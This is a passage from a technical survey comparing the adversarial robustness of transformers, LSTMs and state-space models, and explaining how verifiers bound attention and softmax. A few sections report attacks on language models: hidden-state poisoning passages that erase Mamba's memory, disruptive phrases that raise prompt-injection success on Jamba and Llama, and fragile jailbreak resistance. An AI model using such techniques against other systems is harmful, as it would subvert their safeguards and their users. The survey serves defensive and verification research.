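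They also offered a theoretical reason. Suppose that an attacker changes the vector of one token by Δ, whose length is at most δ. In a single attention head, every other token then has only one changed score, the one for the altered token. For a token with vector $x_i$, that score changes by $x_i^{\mathsf T}z$, where $z = W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}\Delta$ and the two matrices produce the queries and keys. If the token vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, most of them are nearly perpendicular to z, so

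$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|x_i^{\mathsf T}z\big| \;\le\; \frac{C\,\delta}{\sqrt d}, \qquad C=\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|.$$

BERT-base has d = 768, so the average change is at most about Cδ/28. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the altered word changes the current state and, through it, every later state.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the vectors are evenly spread. The single-token attacks on vision transformers described earlier succeed because trained queries cluster, so one key can raise the scores for nearly all of them. C can also be large. The measurements from that work imply that C is at least 61 in the first layer of a trained ViT-B, which more than cancels the factor of 28. The theorem also covers only one layer, and Hsieh and colleagues' plots show the change spreading across the sentence in later layers. For recurrent networks, the argument shows that later states change but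 not by how much, and a forget gate below 1 makes an old change fade. Hsieh and colleagues did find that altering one word moved the LSTM's embeddings by 83% of their length on average and BERT's by 56%, but this was the pretrained BERT.

### Unfamiliar text without an attacker

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, using seven datasets. Each cell in the table gives the score on the kind of text used in training, then the score on the other kind. The first row gives the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100, and the other rows give accuracy. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pretrained on more data.

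| Trained on → tested on | LSTM | CNN | BERT-base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Short expert film reviews → long lay reviews | 87.5% → 78.0% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 91.9% → 87.5% | 95.6% → 92.8% |
| Long lay reviews → short expert reviews | 89.9% → 63.7% | 91.0% → 83.0% | 91.8% → 87.6% | 94.3% → 91.0% |

The transformers usually lose the least, but in the second row the CNN loses no more than BERT. The LSTM's losses depend heavily on which word vectors it uses. These figures are for word2vec, and switching to GloVe reduced the LSTM's loss in the third row from 26.3 to 11.4 points.

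The transformers' confidence was also a better indicator of whether a text was unfamiliar. With a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of unfamiliar texts, BERT-base wrongly flagged 33% of familiar ones, the CNNs 63% to 67%, and the LSTMs 85% to 92%.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the amount of pretraining text can't fully explain the difference, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. However, GloVe supplies only one vector per word, whereas BERT's pretraining shapes the entire network. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, but larger versions of BERT were not. The study included neither a transformer without pretraining nor a fully pretrained LSTM, so it is evidence that pretrained transformers are more robust, but it provides little evidence about whether attention is the reason. By contrast, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*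 (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on partly noisy data and found the pretrained transformers less robust than the older models.

### When the model writes text instead of choosing a label

A sentence can have many good translations, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack on a translation model. Hsieh and colleagues tried to force a chosen word into a translation by changing at most three words of the source. This worked 27.5% of the time against an LSTM and 10.5% against a transformer. They also put one typing error into each sentence and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. BLEU fell from 25.1 to 13.4 for the LSTM and from 34.9 to 26.0 for the transformer. They trained the LSTM themselves but downloaded a trained transformer, so the training wasn't matched.

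By contrast, transformers appeared less robust than LSTMs in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) when the attacker replaced up to three words with close neighbours in embedding space. An attack's success also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Seq2Sick* (2018), attacks forced one or two chosen words into the output 84% to 100% of the time, but forcing a whole sentence was harder and sometimes impossible.

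An attacker who writes a chatbot's entire prompt doesn't need to preserve the meaning of an original text, and succeeds by getting any one of many forbidden replies. Safety training still gives only fragile protection. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that the resistance of seven safety-trained models to jailbreaks changed substantially with the conditions in which they ran.

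Accidental changes to the input also still cause errors. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and altered spacing lower accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, and that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as models with downloadable weights. Much of the variation in robustness is among transformers. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate of 41 models on unaltered requests, but with typing errors it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points. The test used a single random set of errors. How a model splits text into tokens also matters. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compared a standard transformer with one that builds words from individual bytes, and the standard one lost three times as much accuracy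 when the prompt was in capitals.

For years, no recurrent model was large enough to compare with these transformers. An LSTM must process text in order even during training, so it makes poor use of chips that do many calculations at once, and developers used their largest training runs for transformers instead. Even ELMo, the pretrained LSTM model from the first section, had about a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-2.

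### State-space models as a recurrent baseline

State-space models are recurrent networks that developers can train in parallel. They update a state of fixed size at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The entries of $A_t$ usually lie between 0 and 1 and act like an LSTM's forget gate. In Mamba, the best-known of these models, they depend on the current token. *The Evolution of RWKV* (November 2024) still listed as an open question how robust RWKV, a related recurrent design, is compared with transformers.

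Bouri and Saoud trained S4, a predecessor of Mamba, with the same penalty as their other models. Under substitution attacks on IMDB, its accuracy was 43% to 53%, well below the 76% to 84% of their CNN and LSTM. They describe this as the first such test of S4, so others may find better settings.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in one layer of such a model, a token's influence on later outputs shrinks at least exponentially with distance. If the largest entry of $A_t$ is 0.99, for example, the influence is multiplied by at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/23,000, over 1,000 tokens. Changes to recent tokens should therefore matter much more than changes to distant ones. To test this, they fed small photographs to the models as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added random noise to the first or last 32.

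| Model | Unaltered | Noise at the start | Noise at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3, an earlier state-space model | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Accuracy collapses for Mamba and RWKV when the noise is at the end, but not for H3. At its worse position, H3 still has 56.9% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for the transformer, so recency bias alone doesn't determine which model is more robust. Wang and colleagues argue that state-space language models are easier to make violate their developers' instructions, because those instructions come at the start of the prompt, but they didn't test this on text.

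In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) did use text, and tried to erase a model's memory. If a few tokens in a row make the entries of $A_t$ small, Mamba's old state shrinks geometrically and the new input replaces it. A transformer can still look back at the earlier tokens. Le Mercier and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer matched in size (2.8 billion parameters) and training data. Each model read a research abstract, a short disruptive passage and six more abstracts, then answered true-or-false questions about the first one. Averaged over seven such passages, Mamba's accuracy fell from 62% to about 55%. Pythia's stayed between 52% and 53%, but that is hardly better than guessing, so it had little room to fall. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed above 99%, but it had been tuned to follow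 instructions, and the researchers knew of no comparable Mamba model that had been.

Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model, combines Mamba layers with some attention layers. The same passages had almost no effect on it, which suggests that a small amount of attention may be enough to recover information lost from the recurrent state. One optimized passage lowered Jamba's accuracy to chance, but it did the same to the transformer Pythia, so its effect doesn't depend only on recurrence.

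Jamba did worse on prompt injection. Putting a combination of disruptive phrases before the injected instruction raised the attack's success rate from 49% to 74% for Jamba and from 40% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, a transformer. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 27% to 17%. But one of those phrases alone multiplied the success rate by about 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, so recurrence can't be the only cause.

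## Why is attention harder to bound than a ReLU layer?

A verifier finds a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and a rival by bounding each value in the network over all allowed inputs, layer by layer. Attention tends to loosen these bounds more than a ReLU does because it repeatedly multiplies quantities that all depend on the attacker's change to the input.

### Intervals and lines

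The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that may each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 3.5.$$

z₁ and z₂ each pass through a ReLU, and the margin is ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁). Interval arithmetic puts z₁ in [−2, 2] and z₂ in [1.5, 5.5]. After the ReLUs the ranges are [0, 2] and [1.5, 5.5], so the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the proof fails. The true minimum is 1.5. The interval bound is lower because it combines the lowest z₂, which requires x₁ = −1, with the highest z₁, which requires x₁ = 1.

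Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledged that interval bounds can be loose on ordinary networks, but showed that including them in the training loss can make them tight. For a network already trained in the usual way, a verifier generally needs a method that gives tighter bounds.

Linear bound propagation stores linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers, so it keeps track of which quantities move together. The standard version is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Linear layers need no approximation. For a ReLU, suppose the verifier already knows that its input z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z, and if u ≤ 0, it is exactly 0. Only when the range crosses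 zero does the verifier have to approximate, with one line above the ReLU and one below:

$$a\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. CROWN uses only one lower line so that the bounds stay linear. Using both 0 and z as lower lines would enclose the ReLU in a triangle, a relaxation that *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. CROWN sets the lower line's slope to a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the curve. This choice raised the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope.

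In the example, z₂ is always positive, so its ReLU is exact. The margin subtracts ReLU(z₁), so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line for z₁, which is z₁/2 + 1. Substituting gives

$$(x_1-x_2+3.5) - \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) - 1 \;=\; 0.5\,x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 + 2.5 \;\ge\; 0.5,$$

and this proves the margin positive.

CROWN does the same at any depth. It begins with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and checks the sign of each neuron's coefficient. For a lower bound, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its lower line and one with a negative coefficient gets its upper line. Multiplying by the layer's weights then gives a linear function of the layer before, and so on back to the input. What remains is a function A·x + b, and its minimum within ε of the original input x₀ is

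$$A\cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\,\|A\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where p is the norm that limits the attacker. For ℓ∞, the norm of A is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which in the example is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Backward substitution takes absolute values only at this last step, after coefficients of opposite sign have had a chance to cancel. Interval arithmetic takes them at every layer.

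The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN has to run this procedure for every earlier layer first. It still takes only about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. It finds the largest radius it can certify by repeating the whole computation in a binary search over ε.

Smooth activations are only slightly harder to bound than ReLU. Like ReLU, a sigmoid or tanh has one input, so two lines can enclose its curve. One line passes through two points of the curve and the other is a tangent, or sometimes both are tangents. Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% more computing time than for ReLU.

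### Products in an LSTM

Bounding a product of two varying numbers requires planes instead of lines, and researchers faced this problem before transformers, in the gates of LSTMs. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) gave the first certified radii for LSTMs by enclosing each gate's product between two planes. They had no formula for the planes, so they searched for them by gradient descent. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for 4-step sequences and a day for 14-step sequences.

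Their inputs were MNIST digits cut into 4, 7 or 14 pieces that the network reads in order. Each piece may change by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. For networks with 32 hidden units, the table compares the average radius they proved with the average size of the smallest successful change an attack found.

| Steps | Plain recurrent network: proved / attacked | LSTM: proved / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.203 / 1.377 (15%) | 0.232 / 1.332 (17%) |
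| 7 | 0.105 / 1.030 (10%) | 0.140 / 1.073 (13%) |
| 14 | 0.049 / 0.758 (7%) | 0.059 / 0.909 (7%) |

The proved radius falls much faster than the attacked one as the sequence gets longer. This also happens in the plain recurrent network, which has no gates and never multiplies two varying quantities together. So most of the growing gap comes from repeating the recurrent step, and the products seem to add little, probably because one factor in each is a gate between 0 and 1, which limits the product's range.

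*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) also found that precision loss accumulates over the steps. An approximation error at the first step passes through all the later ones, while an error at the last step affects only the output. The paper gives this as the reason certified radii were smaller for early steps. Ko and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in a network that takes pen strokes as input, but attributed it to late points having less influence on the shape of the digit. Both explanations may be right. A certified radius shrinks both when the network is more sensitive and when the bounds are looser, so the radius alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

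### Planes around a query-key product

In attention, no gate limits either factor of the query–key product. Shi and colleagues call the multiplication or division of two quantities that both vary with the input cross-nonlinearity. Their main technical step was to replace the search for planes with a formula. If q lies in [l_q, u_q] and k in [l_k, u_k], then

$$l_k\,q + l_q\,k - l_q l_k \;\le\; qk \;\le\; u_k\,q + l_q\,k - l_q u_k.$$

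Since q ≥ l_q and k ≥ l_k, the product (q − l_q)(k − l_k) is never negative, and expanding it gives the lower plane for qk. Expanding (q − l_q)(u_k − k), which is also never negative, gives the upper plane. Shi and colleagues showed that no other bounding planes leave less volume between themselves and the surface.

For example, let q lie in [1, 3] and k in [−1, 2]. The planes are

$$-q+k+1 \;\le\; qk \;\le\; 2q+k-2.$$

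At the centre, where q = 2 and k = 0.5, the product is 1 and the bounds are −0.5 and 2.5, so each bound is off by 1.5. For any pair of ranges, the gap at the centre is the product of the two widths divided by four, which here is 2 × 3 / 4. The upper plane is exact along the edges q = 1 and k = 2 and loosest at the opposite corner, q = 3 and k = −1, where the product is −3 and the bound is 3.

A second pair of planes is exact along the other edges and equally good on average. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two pairs in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) points out that the best planes for a single product may not give the best bound on the network's output.

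If q and k vary independently, interval arithmetic and the planes both bound this product between −3 and 6. The planes help when q and k depend on the same input. Suppose q = 2 + x and k = 0.5 + 1.5x, with x between −1 and 1. The ranges of q and k are unchanged, so interval arithmetic still gives a lower limit of −3. The lower plane becomes 0.5x − 0.5, which is never below −1, the true minimum of the product.

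A score adds up many such products. With 64 coordinates like this one, the gaps at the centre add up to 96, and dividing by √64 leaves a slack of 12 in either direction. Since the softmax exponentiates the score, the bound on the exponential may be too high or too low by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000. Among 196 tokens with otherwise equal scores, a score that might be 12 higher allows a weight of 99.9%, so the bounds put practically no limit on where the head attends.

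The slack falls quickly as the ranges shrink, because both widths shrink together:

| Widths of q and k | Gap in one product | Slack in the score | Factor after exponentiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 12 | 163,000 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.375 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 1.13 |

The upper line used to bound a ReLU is at most a quarter of the input range's width above the curve. Halving that range halves the gap, while halving both ranges of a product cuts its gap to a quarter. For ranges narrower than 1, a product can therefore be easier to bound than a ReLU whose range is centred on zero.

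Most of the ReLUs in a network may have input ranges that don't cross zero, and a verifier can represent these exactly. It can handle each of the others exactly too, by splitting its range at zero into two cases. A product, however, can be represented exactly only if one of its factors is constant. Splitting one factor's range in half halves the gap between the product and its bounds, but no finite number of splits removes the gap.

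### From scores to the head's output

The exponential has one input and curves upward, so the line joining its ends is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. On a wide range, a tangent at the midpoint can drop below zero. The softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, and if the bounds allow a sum of zero, the reciprocal has no upper limit. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues keep the tangent point less than 1 above the bottom of the range. If a score lies in [0, 4], the exponential at the midpoint is about 7.4, while the bounds there are 5.4 and 27.8.

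The softmax then divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. Shi and colleagues found no simple formula for bounding this quotient directly, because the largest error can occur inside the rectangle rather than at a corner. Instead, they bound the reciprocal of the sum with one line above and one below, then treat the weight as the product of the exponential and this reciprocal, which they bound with the same planes as before. They use the planes a third time to bound the product of the weights and the values. One attention head therefore contains three rounds of products, and the bounds in each round widen the ranges passed to the next.

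This chain also loses the constraint that the weights sum to one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first and third weights total at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3, but the ranges alone would allow it to reach 0.5 and tie with the first. Later verifiers use this constraint or bound the softmax more tightly, as in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023).

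### When every position depends on every other

Attention also makes the bounds slow to compute, because each token's output depends on all tokens, a property Shi and colleagues call cross-position dependency. In the ReLU part of a transformer block, backward substitution can handle each token separately. Once the substitution passes through an attention layer, it needs a separate matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions. With n tokens and m sub-layers, that is on the order of m²n² matrices.

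One solution is to propagate bounds forward through attention and backward through everything else. In the forward direction, the verifier writes each bound as a linear function of the words that the attacker may change. If that is one word out of 30, the other 29 are constants and need no coefficients. This reduces the number of matrices to the order of m²n. The forward direction gives looser bounds because it computes them before coefficients can cancel, so the verifier uses it only where the backward direction takes too much computation.

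The comparison used Yelp reviews and models with hidden layers a quarter of the usual size, so that the fully backward method could finish.

| Method | Average certified ℓ2 radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward throughout | 0.599 | 12 s |
| Backward throughout | 0.947 | 140 s |
| Forward in attention, backward elsewhere | 0.946 | 26 s |

The combination is more than five times as fast as the fully backward method, and its bounds are almost as tight. The speedup depends on the attacker changing only a few positions. If every pixel of an image may change, every token varies, and much of the speedup disappears.

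### What the first verifier could certify

Shi and colleagues trained and tested small transformers that classified text as positive or negative, using two datasets, Yelp and SST, a collection of film-review sentences. The models, trained from scratch, had one to three blocks, four attention heads, 256-dimensional tokens and ReLU activations, and left out part of layer normalization. The researchers did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

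The attacker may move the vector of one word in any direction by up to ε. For comparison, the researchers tried replacing that word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the prediction. The table gives average ℓ2 distances over ten correctly classified sentences from each dataset, none longer than 32 words.

| Dataset | Blocks | Interval bounds | Shi and colleagues | Nearest harmful word | Share proved |
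|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

The gain over interval bounds is about 1,600-fold for one block on Yelp and 100 million-fold for three blocks. The last column probably understates how tight the bounds are, because a point that isn't a word may change the prediction at a smaller distance than any real word does.

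Shi and colleagues considered the gap reasonable compared with earlier results on feed-forward networks, where attacks typically needed changes about ten times as large as the certified radius. That comparison favors the transformers, though, because only one word could be perturbed, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can usually change the whole image. When two words could be perturbed, the average certified radius on Yelp was 0.290 for one block and 0.035 for three, on sentences of up to 16 words.

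A word with a small certified radius should matter more to the prediction, and SST's human ratings of how positive or negative each word is support this. The words with the smallest radii were on average 0.57 points away from neutral, where 2 is the maximum, and those with the largest were 0.01 away. Ranking words by the size of the gradient instead gave 0.47 and 0.40, so the gradient hardly separated strongly rated words from neutral ones.

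### Why depth undoes the advantage of small ranges

In the table, the distance to the nearest harmful word barely changes with depth, but on Yelp the certified radius falls by a factor of nearly seven between one block and three. The deeper models are harder to verify, even though they are about as hard to fool by changing a word.

The slack in a product is small only if its ranges are narrow. In the first block they are, because each range is roughly proportional to ε. The second block starts from the ranges that the first one produced, and these contain both the real effect of the attacker's change and the slack from the first block's products. Write the query and key as their central values plus deviations:

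$$(q_0+\delta_q)(k_0+\delta_k) = q_0k_0 + q_0\,\delta_k + k_0\,\delta_q + \delta_q\,\delta_k.$$

The middle two terms are linear, so the verifier can propagate them exactly. The last term loosens the bound, and it grows with the square of the width.

As a simplified example, suppose each block turns a range of width w into one of width 2w + w², where 2w represents the network's ordinary sensitivity and w² the slack from bounding products. A width of 0.1 then grows to 0.21, 0.46, 1.1, 3.6, 20 and, after six blocks, 445. Without the squared term, the final width would be 6.4. The two sequences are almost the same at first, but the squared term soon dominates once the width passes 1. Starting from 0.01 delays this by only about three blocks, so the attacker's radius would have to be extremely small for the squared term to stay negligible in a deep network.

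Slack from ReLUs also compounds with depth, but the growth stays roughly geometric because each ReLU adds at most a fixed fraction of the width of its input range. Slack from products can grow faster than geometrically, and the illustration leaves out the exponential, which adds more slack.

### Layer normalization

In layer normalization, subtracting the mean is linear, so it is easy to bound. Dividing by the standard deviation σ is harder because it again produces a quotient of two varying quantities, and σ is particularly hard to bound from below.

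To compute the standard deviation σ, the network squares each entry's difference from the mean. If that difference can be either negative or positive, the best linear lower bound on its square that never goes negative is zero. With a larger perturbation radius, this happens to many entries at once. The verifier's lower bound on σ may then be close to zero, and dividing by it may make the bounds on the output extremely wide. The entries can all equal the mean only if the vector is constant, but the separate bounds don't capture this.

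Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division and kept the subtraction, gain and shift. The table compares their version with standard layer normalization and with no layer normalization on the same Yelp test.

| Normalization | Blocks | Accuracy | Certified ℓ2 radius | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| None | 1 | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 |
| Mean only | 1 | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 |
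| Standard | 2 | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| None | 2 | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 |
| Mean only | 2 | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 |

Removing the division increased the certified radius about 25-fold with one block and 75-fold with two, and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. By these figures, the division loosened the bounds more than adding a second or third block did.

The last column shows that the nearest harmful word was about 15 times as far away with standard normalization, probably because the distances are on different scales rather than because the change made the models much easier to fool. The standard model normalizes word vectors right after looking them up, so training can make those vectors longer without much effect on later layers. The change raised the certified radius for one block from 0.13% to 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word.

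Normalization helps the verifier in one respect, because it stops the runaway growth described above. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use the fact that a normalized vector of d entries has a fixed length, so no entry can exceed √(d−1) in magnitude before the gain and shift are applied, no matter how large the incoming error is. But for the 768-dimensional tokens of BERT-base, this cap is about 28 in either direction, and ranges that wide in the next block's queries and keys would make the bounds on its attention scores too loose to be useful.

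Small models trained from scratch can do without layer normalization's division by the standard deviation, and *STR-Cert* (2024), a verifier for vision transformers that read text in images, also uses a normalization that only subtracts the mean. A model already trained with standard layer normalization can't simply drop the division, because the weights in its later layers depend on the rescaling.

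## How tight can bounds on attention be made?

For a single attention head, the best bounds are now four to twenty times closer to the true worst case than those from linear bound propagation, and their error is provably limited. For whole networks, the improvement in certified radius from newer methods ranges from less than 1% to more than a factor of three, and the networks tested are still small.

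The methods differ mainly in which lost information they recover. A verifier loses information when it uses a single plane to bound each query–key product and when it breaks the softmax into steps. It also loses information when it bounds the attention weights without considering how the rest of the network uses them, and when it treats those weights as independent of the values they multiply.

### Choosing the plane under a product

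A verifier can use Shi and colleagues' planes, the second pair, or any weighted average of the two, because a weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane. The best choice depends on what the network does with the product afterwards.

In the earlier example, q = 2 + x and k = 0.5 + 1.5x, with x between −1 and 1. The lower planes −q + k + 1 and 2q + 3k − 6 then become 0.5x − 0.5 and 6.5x − 0.5. If the margin is qk − 5x, these planes used alone give it lower bounds of −5 and −2. Averaging them with weights of one quarter and three quarters gives 5x − 0.5. The 5x cancels the −5x in the margin, which raises the lower bound to −0.5. The true minimum is 0.625, so averaging helps a lot here but still doesn't prove the margin positive.

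Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, give each product its own weights and tune them all by gradient descent to raise the final margin. They use the same kind of one-word test as Shi and colleagues. The table gives average certified ℓ2 radii.

| Dataset | Blocks | Fixed planes | Tuned planes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 5% |
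| Yelp | 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 5% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 9% |
| SST | 1 | 0.466 | 0.468 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.329 | 0.336 | 2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.271 | 0.279 | 3% |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. Checking one radius on a three-block model took up to 100 seconds with blending, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes. Huang and colleagues also tried a curved lower bound, whose average gap is a third smaller than that of any plane. But bound propagation needs planes, so they replaced the curve with one of its tangent planes, which usually did worse than blending.

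Liu and colleagues arrived at the same family of planes by another route. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, the tightest bound they give together is the smaller of the two at each point, which equals

$$U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

This expression is nonlinear because of the ReLU, but replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α that lies below it, as CROWN does, gives the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. Choosing how to blend the planes is therefore the same problem as choosing the lower line of a ReLU, for which verifiers already have good methods. The faster version of their verifier, BuFFeT, uses CROWN's rule to set each α to 0 or 1, while the slower version tunes every α by gradient descent.

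They tested ten models with 140 problems each, measuring the radius in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. With one block, BuFFeT did about as well as the fixed planes on SST and slightly better on Yelp. With six blocks, the rule increased the certified radius up to 1.8-fold, and tuning increased it up to 3.6-fold. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, the largest gain was about 2.7-fold. These gains are maximums rather than averages, and the rule did worse than the fixed planes on some problems.

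The gain probably grows with depth because tighter bounds in one block narrow the ranges entering the next, so the improvements compound. Tuning is slow, though. On the six-block SST model, the average time was 11 seconds with fixed planes, 13 with the rule and 974 with tuning. Some of that time may be avoidable, because BuFFeT starts from random values of α. In one example, it took about 600 steps to match the fixed planes. Huang and colleagues start close to the fixed planes instead.

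### Bounding the softmax in one step

The first verifier bounded the softmax as a chain of steps, which loosens the bounds at every step and drops the constraint that the attention weights sum to one.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues addressed both problems in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), using zonotopes. A zonotope stores each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. If x = 2 + e and y = 1 − e, the verifier knows that x + y is exactly 3. To keep the number of noise terms manageable, it merges some of them along the way. Their verifier also writes the attention weight of token j as

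$$a_j=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne j}e^{\,s_l-s_j}},$$

which removes one of the three rounds of products in a head. As *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* notes, it also enforces that the weights sum to one.

Later papers describe the zonotope verifier's performance differently. In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe it as more precise but slower than the mixed method, which works forward through attention and backward elsewhere. Huang and colleagues describe it as faster than backward propagation but no more precise. Both can be right, because fully backward propagation is slower and slightly tighter than the mixed method.

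*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function* replaces the chain with a single curved bound and takes one tangent plane to it at the end. Its best upper bound uses the logarithm of the weight,

$$\log a_j = s_j-\log\sum_l e^{s_l},$$

which is a concave function of the scores. Over the range that the logarithm can take, the exponential lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Putting the logarithm into that line gives a concave upper bound on the weight, and any tangent plane to a concave function lies above it. In simulations, the older chain did so badly on tokens with small weights that its average error was at least ten times that of simply using each weight's highest possible value.

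The paper tested these planes on three adversarially trained attention networks for MNIST digits. The table gives the share of 500 test images that each method certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 5/256.

| Network | Accuracy | Chain of steps | Best single-step bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.2% | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| Medium | 98.2% | 30.0% | 71.6% |
| Large | 99% | 13.0% | 41.2% |

Both methods certified less on larger networks, even though those networks were more accurate. On a transformer for film reviews, the new bounds added at most 2.2 percentage points, so the softmax was evidently not the main reason the bounds were loose there.

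GaLileo bounds the softmax with planes directly. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is lowest at the corner of the score ranges where its own score is at its minimum and the others are at their maximum. The lower plane passes through that corner. For each score, the plane's slope is either the softmax's slope at the corner or its average slope across that score's range, whichever is less steep. Each slope is calculated separately, so n tokens need only 2n cases, whereas treating all combinations of ranges could need 3ⁿ. On SST and Yelp, GaLileo certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues' mixed method in similar time. It also certified robustness to changes in three or more words at once.

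### Vertex-Softmax

When a verifier works backward from the margin to an attention head, it computes a coefficient for each attention weight, which measures how much that weight contributes to the margin. It then needs the lowest possible sum of the weights multiplied by their coefficients, not a good bound on every weight. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute this minimum exactly when each score may lie anywhere in its own range.

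Write $y_j=e^{s_j}$ for the exponentiated scores and $c_j$ for the coefficients. The weighted sum is then

$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Hold every score except one fixed. As a function of the remaining $y_i$, the sum has the form

$$\frac{c_i y_i+A}{y_i+D},\qquad\text{with derivative}\qquad \frac{c_iD-A}{(y_i+D)^2},$$

where A and D depend only on the other scores. The sign of the derivative doesn't depend on $y_i$, so the sum only rises, only falls or stays constant as that score changes. Moving the score to one end of its range therefore never makes the minimum worse. Doing this for each score in turn shows that the minimum occurs at a corner, where every score is at its top or bottom.

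With K tokens there are 2ᴷ corners, or about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches of an image, but sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 to check, or 197 for the image. The weighted sum is an average of the coefficients, and raising a token's score pulls the average toward that token's coefficient. At the minimum, then, every token with a coefficient below the average has its score at the top of its range, and every token with a coefficient above it has its score at the bottom. The verifier doesn't know the minimum in advance, so it sorts the coefficients from lowest to highest and tries each possible cutoff between raised and lowered scores. With running totals, each candidate takes a single division, so sorting takes most of the time.

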